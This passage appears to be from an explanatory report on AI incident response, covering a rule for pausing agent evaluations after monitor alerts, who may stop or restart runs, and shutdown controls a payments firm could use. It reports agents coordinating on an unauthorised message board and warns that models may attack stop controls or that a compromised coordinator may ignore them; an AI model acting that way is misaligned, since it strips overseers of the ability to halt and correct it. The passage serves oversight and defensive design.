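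The last step of the new procedure requires somebody to show that the run can continue, whereas on 27 June somebody had to be convinced that it should stop. If the procedure had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July and staff had met both time limits, the evaluation would have paused by about 13:03 instead of 17:37.

An hour is still a long time for agents. On the evening of 8 July, they posted an average of about 400 messages an hour on their new board. The half-hour goal also covers only the time after the monitor has found something, so a slow monitor adds to the delay.

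Whether the rule lasts will depend on the false alarm rate. "Conclusively" is a demanding standard, and an evaluation in which agents are supposed to attack software will produce many alerts that are hard to dismiss in half an hour. OpenAI can realistically pause for every severe alert if they are rare, but if they interrupt research every day, staff will be under pressure to classify them as less severe.

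OpenAI is also working on two additions. One would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page quickly. The other would let responders halt all work of a given type, such as every run of one evaluation, without finding each run separately. Planned escalation rules list unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible trigger, so a message board like the one responders found on 27 June could be enough reason to escalate.

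### Who may stop a run

The team that runs an evaluation understands it best, but it has deadlines to meet. On-call staff are more independent and available at night, but may not know whether odd behaviour is part of the test. Executives have the authority but take longer to reach. OpenAI says it will clarify who decides on pauses, isolation, notifying affected parties and returning to normal operation.

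Pausing a run should be easier than restarting it. Anyone on call should be able to pause a run without permission, and should not have to justify a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. A different person, who doesn't depend on the run's results, should approve the restart. On-call staff need a default for cases of doubt as well as the authority to pause, because on 27 June on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. OpenAI's 30-minute rule now provides that default.

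A firm can let the monitor act on its own when the step is easy to reverse, such as holding a message. Letting it stop everything is riskier, because an outsider who learned what sets off the alarm could shut the firm down by sending an email.

Whoever has the authority also needs a way to shut agents down that the agents can't block. OpenAI's report recommends overlapping, independent controls and warns that models may attack those controls. If the command to stop the payments agent passes through the coordinator, a compromised coordinator can ignore it. The firm should be able to disable payments at the bank or at the gateway that holds the bank credentials.

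If an alarm goes off at three in the morning, the firm could let the monitor suspend payments until nine, when a manager checks the account number with the supplier. Most invoices can wait six hours. For the few payments that can't, such as wages due that day, the firm should decide in advance whom to wake.
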